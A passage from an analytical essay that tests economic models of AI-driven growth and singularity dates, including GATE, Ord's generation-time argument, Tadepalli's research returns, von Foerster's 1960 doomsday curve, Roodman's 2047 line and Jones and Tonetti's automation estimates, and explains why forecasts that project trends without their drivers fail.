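In the third module, people and digital workers perform the tasks, and their combined labour produces output together with ordinary capital and a fixed resource such as land. An imaginary planner then divides output between consumption and investment in computers, research and other capital, aiming to maximize consumption over time. More output allows more investment in AI, which in turn raises output.

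By default, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. In Nordhaus's model, an elasticity below 1 made computing irrelevant in the long run. GATE reaches a different result because AI keeps taking over more tasks. If AI can do a fraction f of all tasks and supplies unlimited labour for them, while all the workers move to the remaining tasks, the economy's combined labour is at most

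(number of workers) / (1 − f)^2.5

| Share of tasks automated | Most that AI can multiply combined labour |
|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times |
| 90% | about 350 times |
| 99% | about 120,000 times |

At any given level of automation, labour still limits output, as in Nordhaus's inelastic case, but the limit rises steeply as automation proceeds. Even the 2.5-fold increase in the first row, spread over five years, would be a boom of about 20% a year, although growth would fade if automation stopped there.

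### GATE's results and limits

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% a year requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had not expected such large effects so long before full automation.

Three changes make the model more pessimistic. Developers invest less because they capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors don't know how much AI will be able to automate, and workers who lose their tasks never find new ones. With all three, growth is still 12% a year at 40% automation, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

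The model's dates and amounts are much less believable. With default settings, it predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "far too aggressive to be plausible". It also implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output, because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and bringing full automation forward is therefore worth an enormous sum. The first two pessimistic changes together reduce that share to about 15%. Actual investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching 1% of world output in 2026.

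Potlogea and Ho suggest that the gap is partly evidence that the world invests too little in AI. I find this less convincing than their other explanation, that investors know about obstacles missing from the model. A planner with perfect foresight can easily raise a quarter of world output for computers, but real companies have to borrow the money from people who may doubt that automation will arrive, or that the company will be the one to profit. Including computing in the model has not guaranteed a more accurate date. Even the simplified version of Roodman's curve, which implies growth of almost 9% in 2026, is closer to reality than GATE's default.

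Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, not as its own predictions, and trusts the general patterns more than the numbers. It warns that the model will probably predict poorly near and after full automation. In the model, training mainly serves to automate more of the tasks that people do. Once AI can do them all, spending on training falls to zero, although real AI systems might go on to do things that no person can.

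Another omission matters even more for a mathematical singularity. GATE lets research improve chips and AI software but holds all other technology constant, so its AI systems never invent a better battery or a cheaper way to build houses. *GATE* gives two reasons for this. It keeps the model simple, and letting research improve all technology would often produce hyperbolic growth, where a planner can't easily choose between futures with unlimited consumption. GATE therefore lacks the feedback from output to general technology that drives growth in Roodman's model. This probably makes its long-run growth too low, even though its near-term growth is too high.

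In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub praised the model's attention to bottlenecks and its distinction between hardware and software improvements, which he had not seen in an economic model before. He mainly criticized its use of a single fixed number to describe how well people and AI complement each other. An AI system that does routine work today makes an experienced professional more valuable, but a later one might supervise or replace that professional. If the number changes over time, many of the model's predictions could change too.

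Golub also disliked the idea that AI lets society accumulate labour, since society accumulates software, ideas and computers, while a digital worker is a program that someone switches on when needed. He found the trade-off between training and running AI unclear, because larger models usually cost more per unit of text, which seems to conflict with GATE's assumption that more training makes difficult tasks cheaper. He noted that *GATE* considers why companies might do too little research but not why they might do too much, for example because others bear some of the risk.

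### Why the generation time matters

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, with every gain in software immediately speeding up the search for the next. But someone has to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a mathematical singularity is possible.

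Take the hyperbolic equation dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1. In continuous time, it reaches infinity after one year. Now suppose that each generation takes a year and adds A² to the previous level. After successive years, A is

2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, ...

This soon overtakes any exponential, but it is finite on every date because only a finite number of generations fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount. A formula with even faster growth would give larger numbers but still no singularity.

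Ord therefore lets the length of a generation change. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the times taken by successive generations. A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The total T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + ... is finite, so infinitely many generations fit into a finite time.
- A grows without limit over those generations.

Neither condition can make up for the other. If generation n takes 1/n of a year, there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A, because the times add up to infinity. If it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, there is a singularity even if generation n adds only 1/n to A. Generation times must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite, which is the threshold Moravec had found. The simplified series, with doublings of 2, 1 and ½ years, meets this threshold.

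Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Rewriting the program that surrounds an AI model may take seconds, but the gains from doing so would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Designing a better main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. AI might greatly shorten each of these loops, but each seems to need some minimum time.

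Suppose the first generation takes a year, each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, and each makes AI 50% more efficient. If generations can keep getting shorter indefinitely, efficiency becomes infinite after ten years. If no generation can take less than a month, they reach that minimum after about nine years, when AI is roughly 17,000 times as efficient as at the start. Efficiency then grows exponentially, by a factor of 130 a year, and ten years from the start it is about 650,000 times its initial level.

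The theorem therefore rules out infinite growth, but growth could still be explosive. An economic singularity could still occur even if the generation time never fell below several months. Ord expects a somewhat similar course, in which growth accelerates as AI takes over research, settles at a much faster exponential rate, and then levels off as the possible improvements run out.

Companies improve their systems all the time, so a critic might call separate generations artificial. Ord also considers a continuous model in which today's progress depends on the level of AI some time ago. With a fixed delay, this model can't reach infinity either, so the result depends on the delay, not on progress coming in steps. A delay has the same effect in Roodman's model.

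Early data may not show whether accelerating growth will lead to a singularity. If AI progress went from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, and kept gaining ten percentage points each month, it would accelerate forever without reaching infinity in a finite time.

### Efficiency and capability

Another weakness of the research equation is that it treats having more AI researchers as equivalent to having better ones. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* tries to fix this. He gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Radford.

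Tadepalli divides AI research into many tasks, and some work must be done on each before the others are useful. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing produces on those tasks. The amount of hardware and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

AI progress then faces two ceilings. The first is the total research that people and AI systems could supply together, and without better efficiency, the fixed stock of hardware is spread over more and more tasks. The second is set by the tasks that still need humans, and it has the same form as the ceiling in GATE. An explosion requires both ceilings to rise fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and a fast rise in one doesn't make up for a slow rise in the other.

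For each kind of progress, Tadepalli calculates a return, the number of times the relevant ceiling doubles when research effort doubles once. A return above 1 is enough to sustain acceleration. He estimates efficiency mainly from the fall in the computation needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. His combined figure for efficiency progress is 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold. Research effort, measured by AI companies' staff numbers, grew by 0.86 a year. The return is therefore 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, barely above the threshold.

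Capability is harder to observe because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses estimates from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, of how long a skilled person needs for tasks that AI systems complete half the time. In his data, this time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part due to increased computing, he gets a return of 3.45.

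He then repeated the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible values for the inputs. Efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of the runs, capability returns in 85% and both in 49%. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%. None of the runs in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the runs in the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. I think the finding that efficiency is probably the bottleneck is more useful, though it also assumes that METR's tests are a fair sample of AI research. Those tests are well-defined software and research tasks, but a research group also has to decide which questions are worth asking. If those decisions take much longer to automate than other work of the same length, the estimated capability return is too high.

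The model also leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments, and estimates of how well computing can substitute for researchers vary widely. A fixed stock of chips might limit the number of experiments long before it limits the number of AI researchers. On the other hand, the model never reaches full automation, and it treats AI that is better than any human researcher only as more efficient. For these two reasons, the result may understate the chance of an explosion.

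In this model, lasting acceleration always leads to a mathematical singularity, because its equations are continuous. Ord's theorem shows that growth can keep accelerating without a singularity. If new AI systems take at least some minimum time to build, growth could remain finite even if both of Tadepalli's returns are above 1.

### From an explosion in research to one in output

The models differ in what they allow to grow and what they set from outside.

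| Model | What can grow explosively | What it holds fixed or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | Research community and computing per dollar | Spending, growing difficulty of ideas, world output |
| Research equation with AI researchers | Software efficiency | Hardware, human researchers, world output |
| GATE | Effective compute and world output | Technology outside AI |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency and capability of AI research | Hardware, number of human researchers, world output |

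Of these models, only GATE calculates world output, so only it can produce an economic singularity directly. But it can hardly represent an explosion in software alone. Potlogea and Ho say that software efficiency in GATE could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the entire economy grew at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000%. The other models allow software to improve explosively while the rest of the economy barely changes, but they don't calculate the effect on output.

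GATE's ceiling on labour gives a rough idea of how far apart the two events could be. If a software explosion made AI labour practically unlimited while AI could still do only half of the tasks in the economy, combined labour would rise at most 5.8-fold. That could mean a decade of growth near 20% a year, but growth would then slow unless AI also took over the other half. Some of those tasks are physical, and better software can do them only after somebody has built the machines.

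A more complete model would let AI research speed up other kinds of research too. Tadepalli cites recent work by Tom Davidson and colleagues that treats AI as one sector in an economy-wide network of such feedbacks. Such a model would include the loop that GATE leaves out, but it would also need parameters for how strongly each field helps the others, which are even harder to measure than the returns to AI research.

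## Whether a trend can be projected without its driver

Models that include computing need numbers that nobody has measured well, which is a practical reason to leave it out and extend the output trend instead. People often forecast well without knowing what drives a trend, but this works only while the link between the driver and the quantity being forecast stays the same. A harbour master can predict next month's high tides from past records without understanding gravity, because the Moon will keep pulling on the same water in the same basin. If engineers dredge the channel, the old tables will be wrong even though the Moon hasn't changed.

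For economic growth, suppose that the number of researchers, R, drives the growth of output, Y, and that a richer economy supports proportionally more researchers:

growth rate of Y = a × R

R = b × Y

Together these give a growth rate of ab × Y. A forecaster can estimate the product ab from output alone, without counting researchers, and the forecast works as long as a and b stay constant.

With ab at 0.02 and output starting at 1, this is the earlier hyperbolic example, in which output becomes infinite after 50 years. Suppose instead that the number of researchers stops rising in year 25, when output has doubled. Growth then stays at the 4% a year it has reached, and output in year 50 is 5.4. The two economies have identical output up to year 25, so a forecaster could not distinguish them using output data from those years, even if the data were perfect.

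The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point about economic policy in 1976. His argument, now known as the Lucas critique, was that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people adapt. In the 1960s, many economists believed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation, because the two had moved in opposite directions. But the pattern depended on people not expecting the inflation. Once people expected it, they built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together. Lucas was writing about government policy, but his argument applies to anything that changes the behaviour behind a trend, including a decision by richer families to have fewer children.

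### Armstrong's test

It would help to know in advance which trends depend on a fragile link. Armstrong (2012), in *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*, suggests imagining how history could have gone differently. A non-causal model extends past trends without explaining them. Armstrong considers such a model suspect if a plausible change to history would do either of these things:

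- change the past trends, and therefore the prediction, without changing what actually happens
- change what actually happens without changing the past trends or the prediction

Armstrong's deliberately silly example is a theory that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther published his 95 theses in 1517. If a similar monk had written them in 1217 and been ignored, the predicted date would have been three centuries earlier, even though Western history could have gone on much as before. If asteroids had hit the English Channel after 1517, the predicted date would have stayed the same, but the West might never have dominated the world. A defender could reply that the theory obviously assumed printing presses and no asteroids. Armstrong would count that as progress, because the defender has started to name causes.

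Armstrong then tests three real models. Hanson's model uses the timing and growth rates of earlier growth modes to predict that the next will begin about three centuries after the industrial revolution. A worse climate could have kept people hunting for far longer, and better crops or more domesticable animals could have brought farming forward. Either would shift Hanson's date without making AI easier or harder to build. Conversely, if humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easier to preserve, slice and copy into a computer. Working copies might then have existed by the 1970s, with the history of farming and industry unchanged. Armstrong concludes from these cases that Hanson's model fails.

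Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns fails the test for similar reasons. It covers the whole of evolution, so a few more or fewer asteroid impacts would change its dates. Moore's law passes because Armstrong could not think of a modest change, such as an early bankruptcy at Intel or a missing chip design, that would clearly have stopped it, and it had already survived several changes of technology.

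Commenters objected that the test was uneven. One pointed out that Moore's law rested on about 25 doublings and Hanson's model on about four transitions, so the test might favor the trend with more data. Another complained that Armstrong had tested Kurzweil's model against asteroid impacts but Moore's law only against business failures, though Moore's law would also have held up poorly if half of humanity had died in 1985. Armstrong answered that he had tested each model against the kinds of shock found in its history, such as asteroid impacts for Kurzweil's model and recessions for Moore's law. Recessions had barely affected Moore's law, but he accepted that a worldwide communist takeover might have broken it.

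The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows which alternative histories were possible. After a couple of million years of hunting, people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, which suggests a common cause, perhaps the end of the last ice age, rather than luck. The ancient Greeks knew about steam power, but an industrial revolution may also have needed cheap coal and engines that cost less to run than animals. Anyone who understood these causes well enough to say which histories were possible would already have a causal model and would have little need for the test. Armstrong himself calls the method informal and subjective.

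Counterfactuals are still useful for finding the weak point in an output-only forecast. Better crops in 8000 BCE would have made output grow sooner, which would give Roodman's model an earlier singularity. They would probably have brought computers forward too, as one commenter argued, so the prediction and the outcome would move together. But other changes could delay the outcome without moving the prediction. If human-level AI were much harder to build, world output up to 2019 would have been almost the same, and so would the model's 2047 date, but the supposed cause of the explosion might arrive decades later.

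### The broken loop and how AI could restore it

In Kremer's model, population drove the historical acceleration, and the feedback from income to population ended when rising incomes no longer led people to have more children. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson dates this change in developed countries to about 1880. Income per person in the leading economies has since grown by a fairly constant 2% a year.

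Growth might instead have stopped accelerating because ideas became harder to find. Davidson thinks falling birth rates mattered more. In several standard models, growth would have kept accelerating through the 20th century if population had kept rising with output, even with ideas getting harder to find at the actual rate. The fall in birth rates would have ended the acceleration in these models even if ideas had stayed much easier to find.

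He concludes that models which extend the long acceleration should not be trusted for the period since then, unless AI systems can replace human workers. If a company sold machines that could do any job for less than a person costs, society could add to its human labour by spending output on AI systems. These would produce more ideas and so more output, which would pay for more AI systems. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, an essay about von Foerster's curve, had already described AI as a possible way to turn money into researchers.

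Ordinary machines don't restore the loop. In Davidson's example, if the world kept making laptops and handing them out, people would get more done at first, but eventually there would be more laptops than people could use. An AI system could replace both the laptop and its user, so adding more of them would keep raising output.

The argument gives a good reason to think that growth could start accelerating again, but it doesn't show that output would return to the old curve. That curve's pace depended on how quickly better harvests led to more people, and factories could produce AI workers much faster than families raise children. Output has also fallen behind the curve while the loop has been broken. A forecaster who expects AI to bring about a singularity in 2047 therefore assumes that machines will take over people's role in the loop early enough for output to catch up.

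Davidson bases his own timing on evidence about AI. By his account, a survey of AI practitioners implied a chance of full automation by 2080 of about 30% or 60%, depending on how the question was asked. A colleague who started from the computing needs of the human brain put the chance of human-level AI by then at about 70%, while Davidson's earlier estimate, based on historical analogies, was 15%. These figures all date from 2021 or earlier, but they at least estimate progress in AI, the driver that would have to change.

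Many forecasts of steady growth also project a trend without its driver, because they take the recent pace of technology as given. Davidson found that most theories of that pace produce steady growth only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and that the slightest difference would make growth explode or die away. He assigns about 75% probability to another explanation, that ideas got harder to find but the number of researchers grew fast enough to compensate. The United Nations expects population growth to slow sharply this century, so if this explanation is right, income growth should slow too, unless AI systems make up for the missing researchers.

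### Two speeds of automation

Suppose machines do 1% of the world's research today and people do the other 99%. If the machines' contribution doubles every two years and the human contribution stays constant, the two will be equal in about 13 years. If the machines' contribution doubles every five years, that will take about 33 years. The table measures research in units of the machines' contribution today, so the human contribution is always 99.

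| Years from now | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 4 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 33 | about 93,000 | 97 |

Little of this would show up in output. Suppose that today's 100 units of research improve technology by 1% a year, and that doubling research would double that rate. Ten years ago, technology would have been improving by 0.990% a year in the fast case and 0.993% in the slow case. Over the decade, the difference would have changed the level of output by about 0.03%, which is too small to detect in measurements of world output.

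Ten years from now, machines in the fast case would be only three years from matching people, but technology would be improving by just 1.3% a year, compared with a little over 1% in the slow case. Ordinary booms and recessions could easily hide that gap, even though machines match people twenty years later in the slow case. Someone who had measured machine research directly ten years ago would have found about eight times as much of it in the slow case as in the fast one, a far clearer signal than a 0.03% difference in output.

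In real research, machines may help with some tasks and not others, and the doubling time may change. These complications make it even harder to predict the date of a singularity from past output.

### Von Foerster's date arrives

The best-known date from a curve of this type comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which put the singularity in world population at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The forecast was explicitly conditional, since the subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the previous two thousand years. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reported that a little over eight billion people were alive on the predicted date.

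The date had seemed unusually well supported. Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that Charlemagne, using the same formula and the population figures of his time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also argued that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation, but that figure measures the extrapolation in calendar years since the time of Christ. On their curve, population doubled about five times in the two thousand years of data and would have had to double about six more times by late 2025, then infinitely many times in the final year before the predicted date.

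The next table compares the rounded version of their formula with the actual population in the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2023 | 53 | 8.1 |

Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, by the formula, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula only began to lose accuracy around 1993. But the population growth rate had peaked in 1968, so the formula still seemed accurate for about 25 years after growth began to slow. As late as 1987, the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an update in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which Umpleby lists among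 the follow-ups to the original article. A good recent fit is therefore weak evidence that the driver is still working.

The 1960 paper did examine one link, between population and food. Von Foerster and his coauthors reasoned that people who can communicate cooperate against nature, so a larger population gets better at feeding itself. They expected this to hold for at least three more generations, and so far it broadly has. But the link between living standards and births failed. In Gibbs's article, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children.

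Von Foerster and his co-authors wanted population growth to slow. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculated that it would have to halve the birth rate, to just over two children per family. The global birth rate has since fallen by roughly half. Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* (2026) that he meant to show how hopeless it is to assume an unchanging process, and to urge people to act on population growth. MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) also reads the paper as a case for lowering the birth rate, but notes that von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, never fully revealed his intent. The missed date is therefore evidence against extending the curve, but only weak evidence that he and his co-authors had poor judgement.

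Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refits the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plots 1 divided by population against time, so that hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. The line fits well from about 1700 to 2000 and reaches zero in 2030, close to the original date. After 2000 the data bend away from it.

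Before 1700, population follows a much slower curve, with a singularity in the year 3130. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the industrial revolution and the massive use of fossil fuels. If he is right, the relationship behind the trend changed around 1700, which moved the projected singularity from 3130 to 2030, and it changed again around 2000. The 2026 date from von Foerster's group is close to 2030, which shows that the group described the period after 1700 well, but not that a single process had been at work for two thousand years.

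Yakovenko replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. This projection also lacks a driver, because his formula makes the decline a mirror image of the rise and contains no birth rates or ages. The forecast already looks doubtful, since the population was 8.06 billion in 2023 and growing by about 70 million a year, which would have taken it past his maximum around the end of 2025.

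### Roodman's line in 2026

The 2047 date is still two decades away, but the line behind it can be checked now. In its simplest form, without random shocks, Roodman's curve is

Y = c/(2047 − t)^m

where t is the year. Roodman gives two points on it, $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, both in 1990 dollars. Between them, the time left falls from ten years to one and output rises 61.4-fold. So 10^m is 61.4, and m is about 1.79.

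The growth rate on such a curve is m divided by the number of years left. At the start of 2026, with 21 years left, that is 1.79/21, or about 8.5% a year. Official estimates of recent world growth are a little over 3%.

The line also overstates the level of output. It gives about $79 trillion for 2019, about 8% above the actual $73.6 trillion. For 2026 it gives about $133 trillion. If the world economy has grown by 3% a year since 2019, it is now producing about $91 trillion in the same dollars, so the line is nearly 50% too high. To get back to the line by 2037, the economy would have to grow by about 17% a year from now on.

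This tests the fitted line, not Roodman's full random model, which starts from actual output in 2019 and allows for long periods of slow growth by chance. Davidson used that model to estimate when growth would first exceed 30% a year. The median was 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065, so slow growth in 2026 doesn't refute the model. Still, slow growth before 2019 had already delayed its median explosion year, and seven more years at around 3% would probably delay it further.

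### A hardware date that missed

Forecasts based on computing have also failed. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that the human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He extended a graph of computer speeds to predict that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and he expected human-level AI around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed before 2010, but no AI system of the time came close to general human ability.

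Moravec projected the growth of computing power well but still got the date of human-level AI wrong, because he had no measurement of the link between computing power and intelligence. The amount of hardware that human-level AI needs depends on how good the software is, and in 1988 nobody knew how to write that software or how long it would take to find out. An error in his estimate of the brain's computation would have mattered less. If the brain needed a hundred times more computation than he estimated, the date would have moved by only about seven years, to 2017, at the speed supercomputers were improving. No AI system had general human ability by then either.

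He was not unusual. Armstrong and Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that even the experts' dates contradicted one another. Some of those forecasters must therefore have been badly wrong, whichever trend they followed.

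## What the evidence shows about computing's effect on growth

Moravec could project computing power, but he had no measurement of what people would achieve with it. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti try to measure that link for the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They estimate how much of past growth came from machines taking over tasks, then use the answer to simulate the future. They warn that the numbers in their latest version, from March 2026, may still change.

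Jones and Tonetti model production as a chain of essential tasks. The standard illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had turned brittle in the cold. Within each task, a machine can fully replace a person, and businesses use whichever is cheaper. But one task can't easily replace another, and they set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. For example, a mixing machine can do all of a baker's kneading, but extra dough can't make up for having nobody to shape the loaves.

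Handing a task to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first. Businesses switch when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so at that moment they save nothing. They gain later, because machines keep improving and people hardly do. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a college graduate without a computer is much better at writing essays or inverting matrices today than in 1950. In their model,

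TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

where the baseline is people's own improvement plus everything unrelated to automation, such as better-quality products.

### Measuring seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti take most of their numbers from official statistics, but these don't include the share of tasks that machines do. They estimated that share with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, in what they call their "heroic measurement". For each industry, they asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far businesses had automated each task at intervals of about ten years.

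| US private business | 1950 | 1975 | 2000 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | 33% | 55% | 72% | 81% |
| Capital share of income | 35% | 33% | 33% | 42% |

On these figures, machines take over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. The rate has been fairly steady since 1950, though slightly lower since 2000.

The next step is to work out how fast machines improved. Output per worker, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. Automation contributed to that growth, because workers who lose some tasks can concentrate on the rest, which strengthens the weak links. With an elasticity of 0.3, this effect added 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percentage points a year. Subtracting that from 2.3% leaves a baseline of about −0.1% a year. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, about 1.3 points above that baseline, and machine improvement accounts for the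 difference. Since machines account for only about 35% of income, they must have improved roughly 3.6 points a year faster than people.

This is a minimum, assuming businesses first automate the tasks with above-average labour costs. Jones and Tonetti defend that assumption by citing Moravec's observation that work that is hard for people tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Evolution gave people good eyesight and balance but did not prepare them for tasks such as long division.

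### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti calculate that TFP growth in private business between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower if businesses had handed no more tasks to machines after 1950, while machines kept getting better at the third of tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements would then have had almost no effect on total output.

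The loss in farming over the same period is only 28%. With automation frozen in 1987, the loss is 57% in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and software, and 20% in computers. The computer industry loses a small share because most of its very fast growth is in the baseline.

The 87% figure comes from a thought experiment that assumes engineers would have improved machines just as fast with fewer uses for them. Jones and Tonetti accept that this may not be true. The figure also depends heavily on two uncertain inputs.

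| Assumption | Machines' lead over people, at least | TFP growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 0.1 | 2.2 points a year | 57% |
| Elasticity 0.3 (main case) | 3.6 points a year | 87% |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 6.2 points a year | 134% |
| Elasticity 0.3, half the automation rate | 0.1 points a year | not given |

A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. The last row is the most worrying because, if ChatGPT overestimated the automation rate by a factor of two, the baseline could account for 1.1 of the 1.2 points of growth. Since these figures are minimums, machines might still have improved much faster than people, but the data would no longer show it.

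The main estimate has also changed. In slides from early January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and got the 134%. In the paper a week later, growth would lose "essentially all" of its TFP component without new automation, and Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in their results. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. In all these versions, spreading machines to new tasks mattered a great deal, but the exact percentage is not very reliable.

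### What infinitely good software would be worth

The same model gives a simple formula for the value of doing some tasks infinitely well. Let S be the output of those tasks and N the output of all the others. Total output Y then satisfies

Y^ρ = aN^ρ + bS^ρ, where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

and a and b are fixed weights. In competitive markets, the tasks in S earn a share s = b(S/Y)^ρ of all income, and the others earn 1 − s = a(N/Y)^ρ.

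Now let S become infinite. With an elasticity below 1, ρ is negative, so S^ρ falls to zero and only aN^ρ remains. That term was equal to (1 − s)Y^ρ before the change. If N stays the same, the new level of output, Y′, therefore satisfies (Y′)^ρ = (1 − s)Y^ρ, and

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(elasticity/(1 − elasticity))

The table shows how many times larger total output would become, which depends on the elasticity and on how much people pay for the tasks today. Software is about 2% of US output.

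| Elasticity | Software (2% of output) | A third of output | Half of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited perfect software would make the country about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that all cognitive work accounts for a third of output, or half of what labour earns. They report that making it unlimited would bring a gain of 18% at an elasticity of 0.3, though their formula gives 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a review of Jones's later essay, also reports a gain of 19%, but for replacing half of all inputs, which fits an elasticity of 0.2.

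These gains are small partly because N stays fixed, so the people who used to do the automated work contribute nothing afterwards. In *GATE*, they normally move to other tasks. If all the cognitive workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the labour in those jobs would double. With capital unchanged and an elasticity of 0.3, total output would then rise by about 48% instead of 19%. Many office workers would be worse at jobs such as electrical work than the people already doing them, so the true figure is probably between 19% and 48%. The formula also leaves out any new inventions that the extra cognitive work might produce.

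### The shrinking share of information technology

Jones and Tonetti support their low elasticity with the share of American business income that goes to information technology. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. The number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50-million-fold since the 1970s. Businesses use far more computing than they did, but its price has fallen so much that its owners earn a smaller share of national income, as should happen when the elasticity is below 1.

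The size of the fall in computing's share of income fits an elasticity of 0.3 less well. With a constant elasticity of substitution, the ratio of computing income to all other income changes in proportion to the relative price of computing raised to the power 1 − elasticity. If that price fell 500-fold after 2000, roughly one doubling of price-performance every 2.5 years, an elasticity of 0.3 would have cut computing's share from 4.3% to less than 0.1%. The share actually fell to 3.0%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.94. Information technology includes much besides raw computation, so its price may have fallen far less, but even a tenfold fall would imply an elasticity of about 0.84.

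The model can explain the difference because businesses keep finding new tasks for computers, which pushes the share up while cheaper computing pushes it down. An elasticity of 0.3 applies only while the list of automated tasks stays the same, and the elasticity between capital and labour is higher once that list can grow. The falling share therefore shows that new uses have not kept up with falling prices since 2000. New uses did keep up for a few years in the 1990s, and the decline since then doesn't rule out their doing so again.

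Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but aren't 100 million times more productive, since somebody still has to decide which problem the computer should solve. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones suggested that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing, in which case AI could simply be the next to do so.

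An optimist can answer that AI is the technology most likely to find new uses faster than its price falls. A study of the market for language models, summarized by Taylor (2026) in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, found that the "price of intelligence" had fallen roughly a thousandfold. Yet spending on AI hardware has grown by about 70% a year. If that continued, information technology's share should start to rise. The data behind the 3.0% figure date from 2024 and miss most of the boom. However, companies are building data centres for revenue they expect later, so their spending reflects how useful investors think AI will be rather than how useful it already is.

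All these elasticities also come from fairly modest changes. *Comment on Barnett 2025* discusses an attempt to use the COVID pandemic to estimate how well remote work can replace in-person work. With the optimistic estimate, an elasticity of 10, a thousandfold increase in remote workers raises output 300-fold. With the pessimistic estimate of 0.5, output rises only 1.5- to 3-fold. The comment argues that a formula fitted to past variation was not meant for a thousandfold shock. The same objection applies to Jones and Tonetti's formula, which assumes an infinite shock.

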